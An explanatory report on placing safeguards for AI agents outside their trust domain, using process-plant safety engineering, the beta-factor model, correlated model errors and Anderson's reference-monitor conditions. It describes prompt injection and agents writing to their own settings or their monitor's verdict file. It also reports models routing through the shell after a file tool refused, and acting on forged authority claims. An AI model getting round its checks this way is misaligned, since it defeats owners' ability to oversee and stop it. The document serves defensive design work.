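# Safety Defences Outside the System They Protect: External Revocation, Termination and User Control for AI Agents

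## Trust domains and the places where a defence can sit

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on somebody's behalf, for example by reading files, sending messages, running programs or using online accounts. An external defence is a safeguard that sits outside everything a fault in the agent could alter, and that doesn't depend on any of it to work. One example is a mail company refusing an agent's login. An instruction telling the agent never to delete mail is an internal defence, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

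The idea draws on computer security, which studies how far an intruder can get from one compromised part of a system, and on safety engineering, which studies which safeguards can fail together from a shared cause. Both start from a list of the system's parts. For AI agents that list is recent, and writers disagree on some of it.

### Model, harness, session and access handle

A language model cannot act on its own. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from text to a probability distribution over what comes next, with no side effects and no stored state. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions it chooses. Model and harness together make up the agent. According to de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, software is a harness only if it keeps the model in a loop of reasoning,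 acting and observing, gives it tools, decides what enters and leaves the text it works from, and has at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

There is less agreement on where the harness ends. De Macedo counts the tool interface as part of it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists tools as a separate layer from the model, harness and environment, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also treats the environment as separate. For placing a defence, the useful distinction is between the program and the service it connects to. For example, the harness includes a mail tool that runs inside it, but not the mail company the tool connects to.

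A session is one continuous piece of an agent's work, together with the record that lets the agent continue from step to step. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, uses the word for only the record, an append-only log. If a harness crashes in that service, a new one can read the log and resume where it left off, so a session can outlast the program that started it.

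An access handle is anything an agent presents to reach a resource, such as a token, key or session cookie. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the broader term "carrier" for any object that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. Carriers include credentials, timers, queue entries and scheduled jobs. A timer is not an access handle, because an agent doesn't present it to reach a resource, but it can cause a handle to be used later.

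### A mail assistant on a home computer

For example, an assistant might run on a home computer and sort its owner's mail. Its harness is an ordinary program under the owner's user account. The harness holds a token from the mail service, which lets anyone who presents it read, move, delete and send messages. It also holds a key for the model provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers.

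When a message arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the owner's standing instructions, its notes from earlier days, the descriptions of its tools and the message itself, and sends it all to the provider. The model's reply may contain a tool call, for instance to move the message into a folder for receipts. The harness extracts the call, runs it with the mail token, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. One of the tools writes jobs into the computer's scheduler, so the assistant can, for example, check for a reply in three days. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which people run on their own machines and which timed jobs as well as messages can start.

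### Two meanings of "trust domain"

For the purpose of placing a defence, a trust domain is the set of components that a fault or intruder in one of them could alter or disable. Its edge is the trust boundary. On the home computer, the harness, its settings, its notes, the mail token, the provider key and the scheduled jobs are all in one domain because they are files and processes of one user account. Many assistants of the OpenClaw type are arranged the same way. Pirch and colleagues place the model, the tools, the memory and the file access in a single application-level trust domain. The hosted model is harder to place because it is half of the agent, but a fault on the home computer can't change the model itself, only every word it reads.

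Identity systems use "trust domain" in a different sense. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software a provable identity, defines a trust domain as all the software whose identity documents can be verified with the same root keys. Each domain acts under its own authority. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a similar term, *security domain*, by a security policy and a single administering authority. Both definitions group components by who vouches for them or who governs them, not by which ones would fail together.

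The two senses give different boundaries in the mail example. The owner's phone and the assistant both hold logins that the mail company issued, so one authority vouches for both, but a fault in the assistant cannot alter the phone. A backup program on the home computer may have no login to the mail service, yet the assistant could overwrite it because both run under the same user account. SPIFFE assumes that one piece of software cannot steal another's credentials, but does not cover how to ensure this. It also advises separate domains for environments with different security practices, so the identity boundary and the fault boundary may lie close together in a carefully run organisation, but there is no reason to expect this on a home computer.

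OpenClaw's own documentation draws the line by reach: treat anyone who can modify the host's configuration as a trusted operator. Applied to software, that rule has an odd consequence. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents that run from the command line, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in the most permissive mode each of them could write to its own settings file. (They showed that the file is writable, not that the program goes on to adopt the change.)

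### Seven places for a safeguard

Suppose the owner wants the assistant never to delete mail. The safeguard could sit in at least seven places, and how exposed each one is depends on the fault:

- A *misled model* chooses a harmful action, through its own error or because an incoming message contained instructions that it followed (prompt injection).
- A *harness fault* is a bug or a bad setting in the surrounding program.
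- An *account intruder* runs code on the home computer with the owner's ordinary rights.
- An *administrator intruder* controls the whole machine.

| Place | Safeguard in the example | Who can change it | Faults that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | "Never delete mail" among the standing instructions | The owner, and any program that can write to the instruction file | All four. A misled model need not change the text, only fail to follow it |
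| Check in the harness | Code that refuses the delete call | The harness's developer; the owner through settings; the agent, if it can write to those settings | Harness fault and both intruders; a misled model too, if it has a tool for running commands |
| Separate process on the same machine | A watcher that must approve each deletion | Whoever controls the account it runs under | Under the owner's account, much the same faults as for the harness check. Under an account of its own, the administrator intruder |
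| Gateway on another machine | A small relay that holds the mail token and forwards only permitted requests | Whoever administers that machine | None of the four, provided the home computer holds neither a copy of the token nor a login to the relay |
| Model provider | A filter on the model's replies, or a refusal to answer | The provider's staff; the owner, for the owner's own key | None can alter it, but a scheduled script that needs no model never passes through it |
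| Mail service | A token without the right to delete, or withdrawal of the token | The service's staff; anyone logged in as the owner | None through a token that cannot change account settings; either intruder, if the owner's browser on that computer is logged in |
| User | The owner approves deletions, or removes the assistant's access from a phone | The owner | None can alter the owner's decision, but all can falsify what the owner sees on the home computer |

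Defences in the prompt row are the weakest, though how weak depends on the model. Standing instructions reach the tools only through the model, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override them. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests of how models respond to forged claims of authority. In a fully logged re-run, 25 of 509 executed actions came in responses that also identified the claim behind the request as forged. Other models in the tests held back once they had noticed the forgery. A prompt instruction may therefore work well with one model and fail with its replacement, and none of the prompt defences in the study provided a general boundary across all the models.

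A check in the harness has a different weakness, which is that it covers only one route to an action. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside its working folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write there. When they let a real model choose, it ended up writing the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a scripted run, with no model making choices, had already shown that the route exists. For the mail assistant, the equivalent route is a command that reads the token from disk and calls the mail service directly, bypassing the tool that contains the check.

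Moving the check into its own process often adds little protection if that process runs under the same user account as the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* also reports that, under all three agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, including API keys. Protecting the check requires a separate account or a sandbox (a restricted environment that the operating system enforces). Of the projects examined in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 45% ran the agent's work in child processes with only partial separation, 31% used containers with file and network controls, and 17% had no isolation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what can run at all, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking, and notes that the two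 fail independently.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks these places by how hard they are to bypass. Enforcement by a cloud platform ranks highest. Operating-system enforcement also ranks high, because bypassing it requires a flaw in the operating system. This order fits the table, although difficulty is a matter of degree and does not indicate who administers the control.

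The gateway row depends most on its conditions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts a proxy between agents and an organisation's data. In its threat model, an attacker can control the agent's task or the text returned by permitted reads, but cannot modify the policy, fake the agent's identity or bypass the proxy. Somebody has to make these assumptions true when installing the proxy. At home, that means moving the token to the relay and deleting every copy on the computer. A component called a "gateway" may also be part of the agent. Pirch and colleagues, for example, use the word for the part of an assistant that receives incoming messages.

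### Preventing, detecting, and stopping what follows

Safeguards differ in when they act as well as where they sit. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) sorts the mechanisms of a harness into preventive, detective and corrective ones, plus structural limits, such as sandboxes and quotas, that hold whatever the model does. Suppose the assistant sets out to delete 400 messages. Prevention refuses the first call, so no messages are lost. Detection flags the burst of deletions but does not save any messages by itself. Stopping further deletions after the first 40 saves the remaining 360 messages but does not recover those already deleted.

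The two main ways to stop what follows are revocation and termination. Revocation withdraws a permission at the place that checks it, so the access handle no longer works; in this example, the mail service stops accepting the token. Termination ends the agent's running process or session, or cuts off the model output the agent needs to continue.

The places differ in which of these jobs they can do. The mail service can refuse a deletion, detect a burst of them and withdraw the token. The model provider can read the model's replies and stop producing more, but it cannot see what a script on the home computer does with the token. An instruction in the prompt can only help with prevention, and it may fail.

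A defence may also do different jobs in different places, and it is then only as strong as its weakest part. For example, a monitor on another machine might reliably spot the deletions and respond by sending the assistant a message to stop. Although the detection is external, the stop is cooperative, meaning it takes effect only if the agent or its harness acts on the message, and a misled model may not.

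### Outside one component, inside another

A defence is external only in relation to a particular part of the system, as Anthropic's redesign of its hosted service shows. In the first version, the session log, the harness and the code that Claude wrote shared one container with the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. For customers' own tools, it put the tokens in a vault that neither the container nor the harness can read. A proxy takes a request tied to the session, fetches the right token from the vault and makes the call.

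The vault is therefore external to the container and the harness, but not to the platform. Someone who gained control of the company's administration of the service could presumably reach the vault, the proxy and the harness together. A faulty harness cannot leak a token it never sees, but it can still send the proxy requests that use it, so some other check has to determine whether a particular use is acceptable.

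*SecureClaw* (2026) analyses such a case component by component. Its design keeps protected text in a separate store behind a gateway. The gateway is outside the domain of a runtime fault, so the design's guarantees on authorising requests are meant to hold even if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, is hostile. Confidentiality fails if an attacker compromises either the gateway, which can disclose what it reads, or the store, which holds the protected text.

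The same thing happens on a single machine. Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model call as a permission monitor, which approves or blocks the actions an agent proposes. Li and colleagues gave both monitors five kinds of broken reply, from empty text to a dropped connection, and the action stayed blocked in all ten combinations. Each monitor is separate from the model call that proposed the action, but both read text that the agent wrote. Codex CLI's monitor also keeps its verdict in a file that the agent can write to, which puts the monitor in the same trust domain as the agent it judges. Li and colleagues did not try to craft text that would win approval for a harmful action, so their results don't show how easily an agent could persuade such a monitor.

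## Common-mode failure and the argument for placing a defence elsewhere

If an agent can write to the file that holds its monitor's verdict, a single fault can defeat both the agent and the monitor. Engineers who build chemical plants and nuclear reactors have worked on this kind of problem for decades and have a simple way to estimate how much protection it removes.

### Independent, common-cause and common-mode failure

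Suppose two safeguards protect the mail in the earlier example, and each misses one unwanted deletion in a hundred. Their failures are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both miss the same deletion is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The first edition of IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, defines a *dependent* failure as one whose probability is not a simple product of this kind (IEC, 2003).

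The standard also distinguishes failures with a shared cause from failures that look alike. A channel is a set of parts that can do the job by itself. In a *common-cause failure*, one or more events make separate channels fail, which makes the whole system fail. In a *common-mode failure*, two or more channels fail in the same way and give the same wrong result. An intruder who deletes one safeguard's settings and feeds false approvals to the other causes a common-cause failure, even though the two safeguards fail differently.

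In the wider sense used here, a common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail together, whether or not they fail in the same way. When deciding where to place a defence, the shared cause matters more than how similar the failures are.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers most often quantify shared causes of failure with a model that Fleming proposed. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as applying to a group of components that do the same job, and as splitting each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that fail the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of that rate due to common-cause events. IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which IEC 61511 builds, still uses this model by default.

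For two similar safeguards, each of which fails with probability p when it has to act:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both safeguards. The second is the chance that both fail for separate reasons. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, which gives a total of about 0.00108, or about 11 times the figure for independent safeguards.

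| β | Chance that both fail (p = 0.01) | Compared with independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | the same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.00305 | 30 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times; the second safeguard adds nothing |

According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, β is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Analysts sometimes estimate β by grading a design on a list of sub-factors and adding up the points. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses eight sub-factors, and its β ranges from 0.1% for a design with the best grade on all of them to 30% for one with the worst.

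Shared causes of failure matter relatively more as the individual safeguards improve. If each safeguard fails once in a thousand times and β stays at 0.1, the chance that both fail is about 0.0001, which is a hundred times the figure for independent safeguards. IEC's guidance warns that dependent failures may dominate in systems that must meet its two most demanding safety levels. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. In the example with p = 0.01, it lowers the chance that all of them fail from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the shared cause disables the third safeguard too.

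The published values of β shouldn't be carried over to AI agents. They describe equipment designed to be redundant. Two checks that run under one user account share nearly everything, so their β is probably much higher. And unlike corrosion or a power cut, an intruder can look for the shared cause and trigger it on purpose. The model is still useful for seeing which term a proposed change would reduce.

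### Why process plants separate shutdown from control

A refinery or chemical plant usually has two automatic systems. The *basic process control system* keeps temperatures, pressures and levels within their normal range by reading sensors and adjusting valves. The *safety instrumented system* shuts down part of the plant when it detects dangerous conditions. It has its own sensors, controller (the "logic solver") and valves.

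IEC 61511-2 (IEC, 2003), the guidance on applying the standard, explains what can go wrong if the control and safety systems share a level sensor. Suppose the sensor on a tank fails and reads too low. The control system then opens the valve to fill the tank. The safety system should stop the filling when the level gets too high, but it relies on the same sensor, so the fault that causes the overfilling also keeps the safety system from stopping it.

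A shared valve has the same effect if it sticks open. IEC says that sharing a sensor or valve in this way is hard to justify even at the lowest of its four safety levels, and that the higher levels normally need separate ones.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists further reasons for separation. Engineers change the control system much more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without putting the protection at risk. A separate safety system is also easier to test and to secure against tampering, and showing that it works takes less analysis. The same reasoning applies to the mail assistant. Its developers may update the harness every week, while a small relay that only forwards permitted requests could stay unchanged for a year, and somebody could check all of its code.

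IEC sets a requirement similar to a trust boundary for controllers that run both safety functions and other functions. The safety functions are adequately independent only if neither a failure of the other functions nor the ability to reprogram them can cause a dangerous failure. IEC also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety system's logic solver, so designers don't assume that the safety system is free of faults.

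In practice, the separation varies. The 61508 Association describes a range from "air-gapped" designs, where the two systems share no network, workstation or hardware, to designs where both run in the same controller. It says that integrated designs are becoming more common and that security risks grow with integration. Intruders have reached safety controllers over a network at least once, in the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant.

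### What a layer must show before it earns credit

Industrial plants usually have several protections against the same accident, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. *Layers of protection analysis* estimates how much these reduce the risk together. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by the chance that each layer fails. Multiplying is only correct if the layers are independent. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* says that the simplified arithmetic is valid if the analyst follows the method's rules for what counts as a layer, but that even then it gives only an order of magnitude.

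For example, a tank might overflow when its level control fails. Teaching slides from Purdue University say a control loop typically fails once in ten years. Suppose an alarm that prompts an operator to stop the flow fails one time in ten, and a safety system fails one time in a hundred. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one overflow in 10,000 years. If the alarm uses the sensor whose failure started the problem, it cannot help, and the estimate becomes one in 1,000 years. If the safety system uses that sensor too, the tank overflows about once every ten years.

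Before crediting a layer, the analyst must therefore show that it is independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer. Slides by HSE (2016), the British safety regulator, add that the layer must be effective by itself. It must detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out without relying on another protection. There must also be documented evidence for all of this. An alarm that nobody has time to act on would not be effective, however reliable the siren is.

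In a podcast episode from the consultancy Kenexis, recorded in January 2025, Ed Marszal explains that the current IEC standard lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective function in the control system. He advises against claiming any credit for a control loop if its own failure started the scenario. Marszal, who sits on one of the committees behind the standard, says that strict independence would allow only one part of a scenario to run through the control system. The committee thought this too restrictive and allowed two as a compromise.

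Under these rules, the check in the mail assistant's harness would get no credit against a harness fault, because the fault is in the same program as the check. The check might get some credit against a misled model that has no other way to delete mail.

After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, companies running similar sites sent the regulator their analyses of how a tank might overflow. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Some handled the dependence between causes and protections inconsistently. Some divided a cause into components and multiplied their probabilities as if the components were independent, which could make accidents look unrealistically rare. At one site, operators watched the level gauges and would start a manual shutdown if a tank got too full.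 An alarm was wired independently of the gauges, but it also relied on an operator to start a manual shutdown, so both protections depended on the same people.

### The argument in four steps

The case for placing an agent's defences elsewhere has the same structure as the case for a separate shutdown system:

1. A fault or intruder in the agent's trust domain can alter or disable anything in that domain.
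2. An external defence needs nothing from that domain in order to work.
3. The defence can still cut off something the agent needs in order to do harm.
4. So the fault that makes the defence necessary does not also disable it, and the defence can still stop the harm.

The claim about what a fault can alter is true by the definition of a trust domain. It is pessimistic, since most bugs in a harness never touch most of the files they could. But because it assumes the worst, the owner only needs to know how far a fault could reach and doesn't have to predict which fault will occur.

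A defence has to control something that the particular harm requires. In a plant, the safety system can override the control system even where both use the same valve, because it is wired to cut power directly at the valve's actuator. The mail service is in a similar position in the example, because every deletion needs a token that the service accepts. The model provider is in a weaker position, because a scheduled script can delete mail without the model.

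A short calculation shows how much the argument is worth. Let d be the chance that a fault which makes the agent dangerous also disables the safeguard, and let p be the chance that the safeguard fails for some unrelated reason. The chance that the safeguard fails when the owner needs it is:

d + (1−d)p

If d = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this is 0.505. Making the safeguard ten times more reliable (p = 0.001) only lowers it to 0.5005. Moving the safeguard so that d = 0, with p still at 0.01, lowers it to 0.01. If an intruder can edit the harness, d is close to 1 for any check inside it, so writing the check more carefully hardly helps.

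Making the agent more reliable instead would also reduce harm, because the rate of harm is the rate of dangerous faults multiplied by the chance that the safeguard fails, and halving either one halves the result. But a more reliable agent is still dangerous when it does fail, and d describes those occasions. A stronger objection to an external defence is that an internal check often has more information. The harness can compare a deletion with the owner's request, while the mail service may receive only a valid token and a message number. An external defence could therefore have a low d and still have a high p, because it lets through harmful requests that look ordinary. Placing a defence outside the agent prevents the agent's fault from disabling it but doesn't ensure that the defence works well, so it is no reason to remove the internal checks.

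The least certain claim is that the defence needs nothing from the agent's domain. A diagram may show the agent and the defence as separate boxes but omit something they share, such as a login service, a misunderstanding or a kind of model. Some of these shared causes lie outside the agent's domain, so a defence can meet the definition of external and still fail at the same time as the agent.

### Shared infrastructure: OpenAI's outage of December 2024

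OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of machines, which it manages with a system called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a *control plane*, through which engineers administer it, and a *data plane*, where the services run. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI rolled out a monitoring service to collect detailed measurements from the control planes. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to that cluster's control plane. The control planes of most of the large clusters stopped working under the load.

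Alerts went off at 3:13 pm, and by 3:16 pm, when customers first noticed problems, the engineers knew that the new service was responsible. They only had to remove it to fix the problem, but they needed the control plane to do that, and the overload had locked them out of it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm and the last at 7:38 pm, more than four hours after the diagnosis.

They regained access by reducing the size of the clusters, adding capacity to the overloaded servers and blocking network access to the administrative interfaces. The network block resembles an external defence because it stopped new requests without waiting for the overloaded servers to recover.

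The monitoring service was part of an effort to make the systems more reliable, and the incident involved no attack and no misbehaving AI agent. OpenAI had tested the service, but on a cluster too small to show the effect. In the larger clusters, stored copies of network addresses kept the services running for up to about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares the lockout to Facebook's 2021 outage, in which engineers had similar trouble, and notes that a production failure sometimes also breaks the systems operators need for their own work.

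An operator who runs agents on such a cluster and stops them with commands to its control plane would face the same problem. An agent stuck in a loop of resource-intensive requests could block its own stop command without intending to resist. The outage also shows that programs can keep running for a while after operators lose control of them. OpenAI planned to make its services survive longer without the control plane. This would help customers, but an operator trying to stop an agent would have to wait longer unless OpenAI also provided the emergency access to the control plane that it planned at the same time.

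The same thing can happen at home. The owner might try to cancel the assistant's model key from a phone, a seemingly separate device. If the model provider sends its login codes by email, the code arrives in the mailbox that the assistant is emptying.

### Shared misconceptions: Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Two defences can run on different machines in different buildings and still contain the same mistake. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to avoid this with *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

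In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

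Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that the paper's statistics imply for independent failures. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The totals hide large differences between pairs. Most pairs with one program from each university never failed on the same input. But one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them too. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. As a backup for the Virginia program, the California program would have failed every time it was needed.

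The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision the programs had to use. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

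Knight and Leveson state several limits of their experiment. It used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. A designer who relies on independence at that level therefore has to assume it.

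A similar mistake could happen in the mail example. The harness developer and the relay developer both block the delete command, but neither thinks of moving messages to the bin, which the mail service empties after 30 days. The messages still disappear, even though the relay is on another machine where no intruder on the home computer can touch it.

The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. The independence of the versions depends partly on whether the models that write them are independent of each other.

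### Shared judgement: models that make the same mistakes

A language model can also serve as the defence. For example, another company could run a monitor that uses a different model from the agent's to judge whether each deletion is reasonable. The monitor would be in a separate trust domain, except for any text it reads that the agent wrote. But the two models have probably learned from much of the same material, so they might misjudge the same requests.

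In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face data, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the Helm questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

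More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Goel and others, who used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in these studies are older than those in use in late 2026. If the pattern has continued, newer models will make even more similar mistakes, but that is an extrapolation.

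These percentages are not values of β. Estimating β for an agent and its monitor requires knowing how often the monitor errs when the agent does. Kim and colleagues' headline figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they measure how often the models chose the same wrong answer, not how often they erred together. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract any two models that half understood the question. Exam questions are also quite different from emails designed to deceive.

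Their experiment with models as judges is closer to what a monitor does. They used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It often overrated models from its own company by more. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A monitor with these faults would approve some of the agent's mistakes and block some of its correct actions.

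### What location removes from β

β can be treated as a sum, with one part for each kind of shared cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both safeguards for the mail run on the home computer and that β is 0.1, of which faults on that computer account for 0.06. If the owner moves one safeguard to the mail service, the 0.06 disappears and β falls to 0.04. With p still at 0.01, the chance that both fail drops from 0.00108 to about 0.0005, which is still about five times the figure for independent safeguards.

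Placing a defence elsewhere protects it from problems that can disable it only by reaching it, such as a harness bug, an intruder on the computer or a power cut at home. The defence and the system can still fail together through shared networks, login services or administrative tools unless the owner separates those too, as the December 2024 outage shows. Separation also doesn't protect against a mistake that is already present in both places.

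For mistakes of that kind, IEC distinguishes identical separation, which uses the same technology twice, from diverse separation, which uses different technologies. Identical separation helps against random failures. Diverse separation also makes systematic faults less likely to affect both systems. IEC gives the example of a safety system that fails about once in 3,300 demands. It rejects multiplying the failure rates of two such systems to conclude that they would fail together only once in more than ten million demands, because both might have the same specification, similar technology and the same installers. With a β of just 0.05, the model above predicts that both would fail together about once in 65,000 demands.

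IEC suggests pairing the first system with a much simpler one built from a switch and relays, which fails about once in 130 demands. In theory, the pair would fail about once in 430,000 demands, though IEC expects the real figure to be somewhat worse because the two systems still share some causes of failure. A simple second safeguard that works differently may therefore add more protection than a second copy of a good one. For the mail assistant, that safeguard could be a fixed limit of 20 deletions a day, enforced at the relay. The limit doesn't depend on any judgement about whether a message matters, so a deceptive email cannot create an exception.

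Safeguards can also fail together because the same people build and run them. The 61508 Association notes that fully separate systems usually come from different suppliers with different design teams, while integrated ones risk having the same person or team design, modify and maintain both. For integrated systems, it recommends separate teams, documents and procedures. Anthropic's token vault and harness share this risk because one company runs both.

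Choosing a different supplier may reduce common-mode failure less for models than for valves. In Kim and colleagues' data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. Pairs from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on Hugging Face and about 2 points more often on Helm, so using a monitor from another company would leave most of the overlap in place. A fixed rule or a human reviewer probably differs more from the agent's model than another model does.

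Diversity has drawbacks. IEC points out that identical equipment reduces the chance of maintenance errors, especially where the alternative is a component the staff have never used. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) notes that diversity doesn't remove shared causes entirely. Knight and Leveson concluded that relying on chance to make programs different may not be effective. They recommended that software engineers copy hardware designers, who look for the specific ways their components could fail together and then change the design to remove them.

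## Tests of whether a defence is outside

A 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force set out three conditions that show where somebody could alter or avoid a safeguard. Researchers now apply these conditions to defences for AI agents.

### Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposes a defence against a user who has a legitimate login and can run any program. The Air Force needed one because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. An AI agent is in much the same position as such a user, because its owner has already given it access.

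The proposed defence, a *reference monitor*, checks a list of what each program may do every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In the mail example, the assistant's row might have "read, move" under messages and nothing under account settings.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

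- *It is always invoked.* If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves.
- *It is tamper-proof.* The programs it governs cannot alter it.
- *It is small enough to analyse and test completely.* Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The study applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its area of memory. To read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, which ran most of its code with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as part of the check didn't help, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

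A defence outside the agent's trust domain meets the condition on tampering by definition. It may still fail the other two conditions if the agent has another route to the same action or the defence is too complicated to check. Anderson also excluded several things that the conditions assume, including reliable identification of users, physical security and working hardware.

### Applying the conditions to the mail assistant

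Suppose the relay from the earlier example holds the mail token and forwards only permitted requests. It is always invoked if nothing on the home computer can reach the mailbox by another route. If the owner's browser is logged in to the mail service, it provides another route and is therefore an exemption. Under Anderson's rule, the browser is then part of the security mechanism, but it is far too large to test completely.

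*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to networks, where a policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. The paper proposes that agents start with no network access. For each task, a trusted authority would grant a revocable permission limited to a named destination, type of data and purpose.

Whether the relay is tamper-proof depends on how the owner administers it. If the home computer stores the relay's administrator password, an intruder on that computer can change the relay's rules. The owner could avoid this by administering the relay only from a phone.

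The relay could also be small enough to check completely, perhaps a few hundred lines of code. In contrast, nobody at home can alter the mail service's checks or get around them to reach messages on its servers, but the owner can't examine its code and has to rely on the company's record instead. This is weaker than a complete test, although the company probably runs its service more competently than most people would run a relay.

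A small check can't make fine judgements, though. Tran and colleagues point out that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much information with an approved one. They would send such cases to a second, context-aware check, and an organisation could approve particular models for it. Adding this check makes the mechanism more useful but much harder to verify.

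### The Ring-0 audit of agent defences

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of agent defence against Anderson's conditions.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt; marking untrusted text with delimiters | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source, or to separate instructions from data | Partial | Fail | Fail |
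| Hooks that intercept tool calls; isolating the processing of untrusted text; limits on which tools the agent may call; proactive monitoring | Pass | Pass | Partial |
| Rules in a constraint language; formally specified policies; sandboxes on the host | Pass | Pass | Pass |

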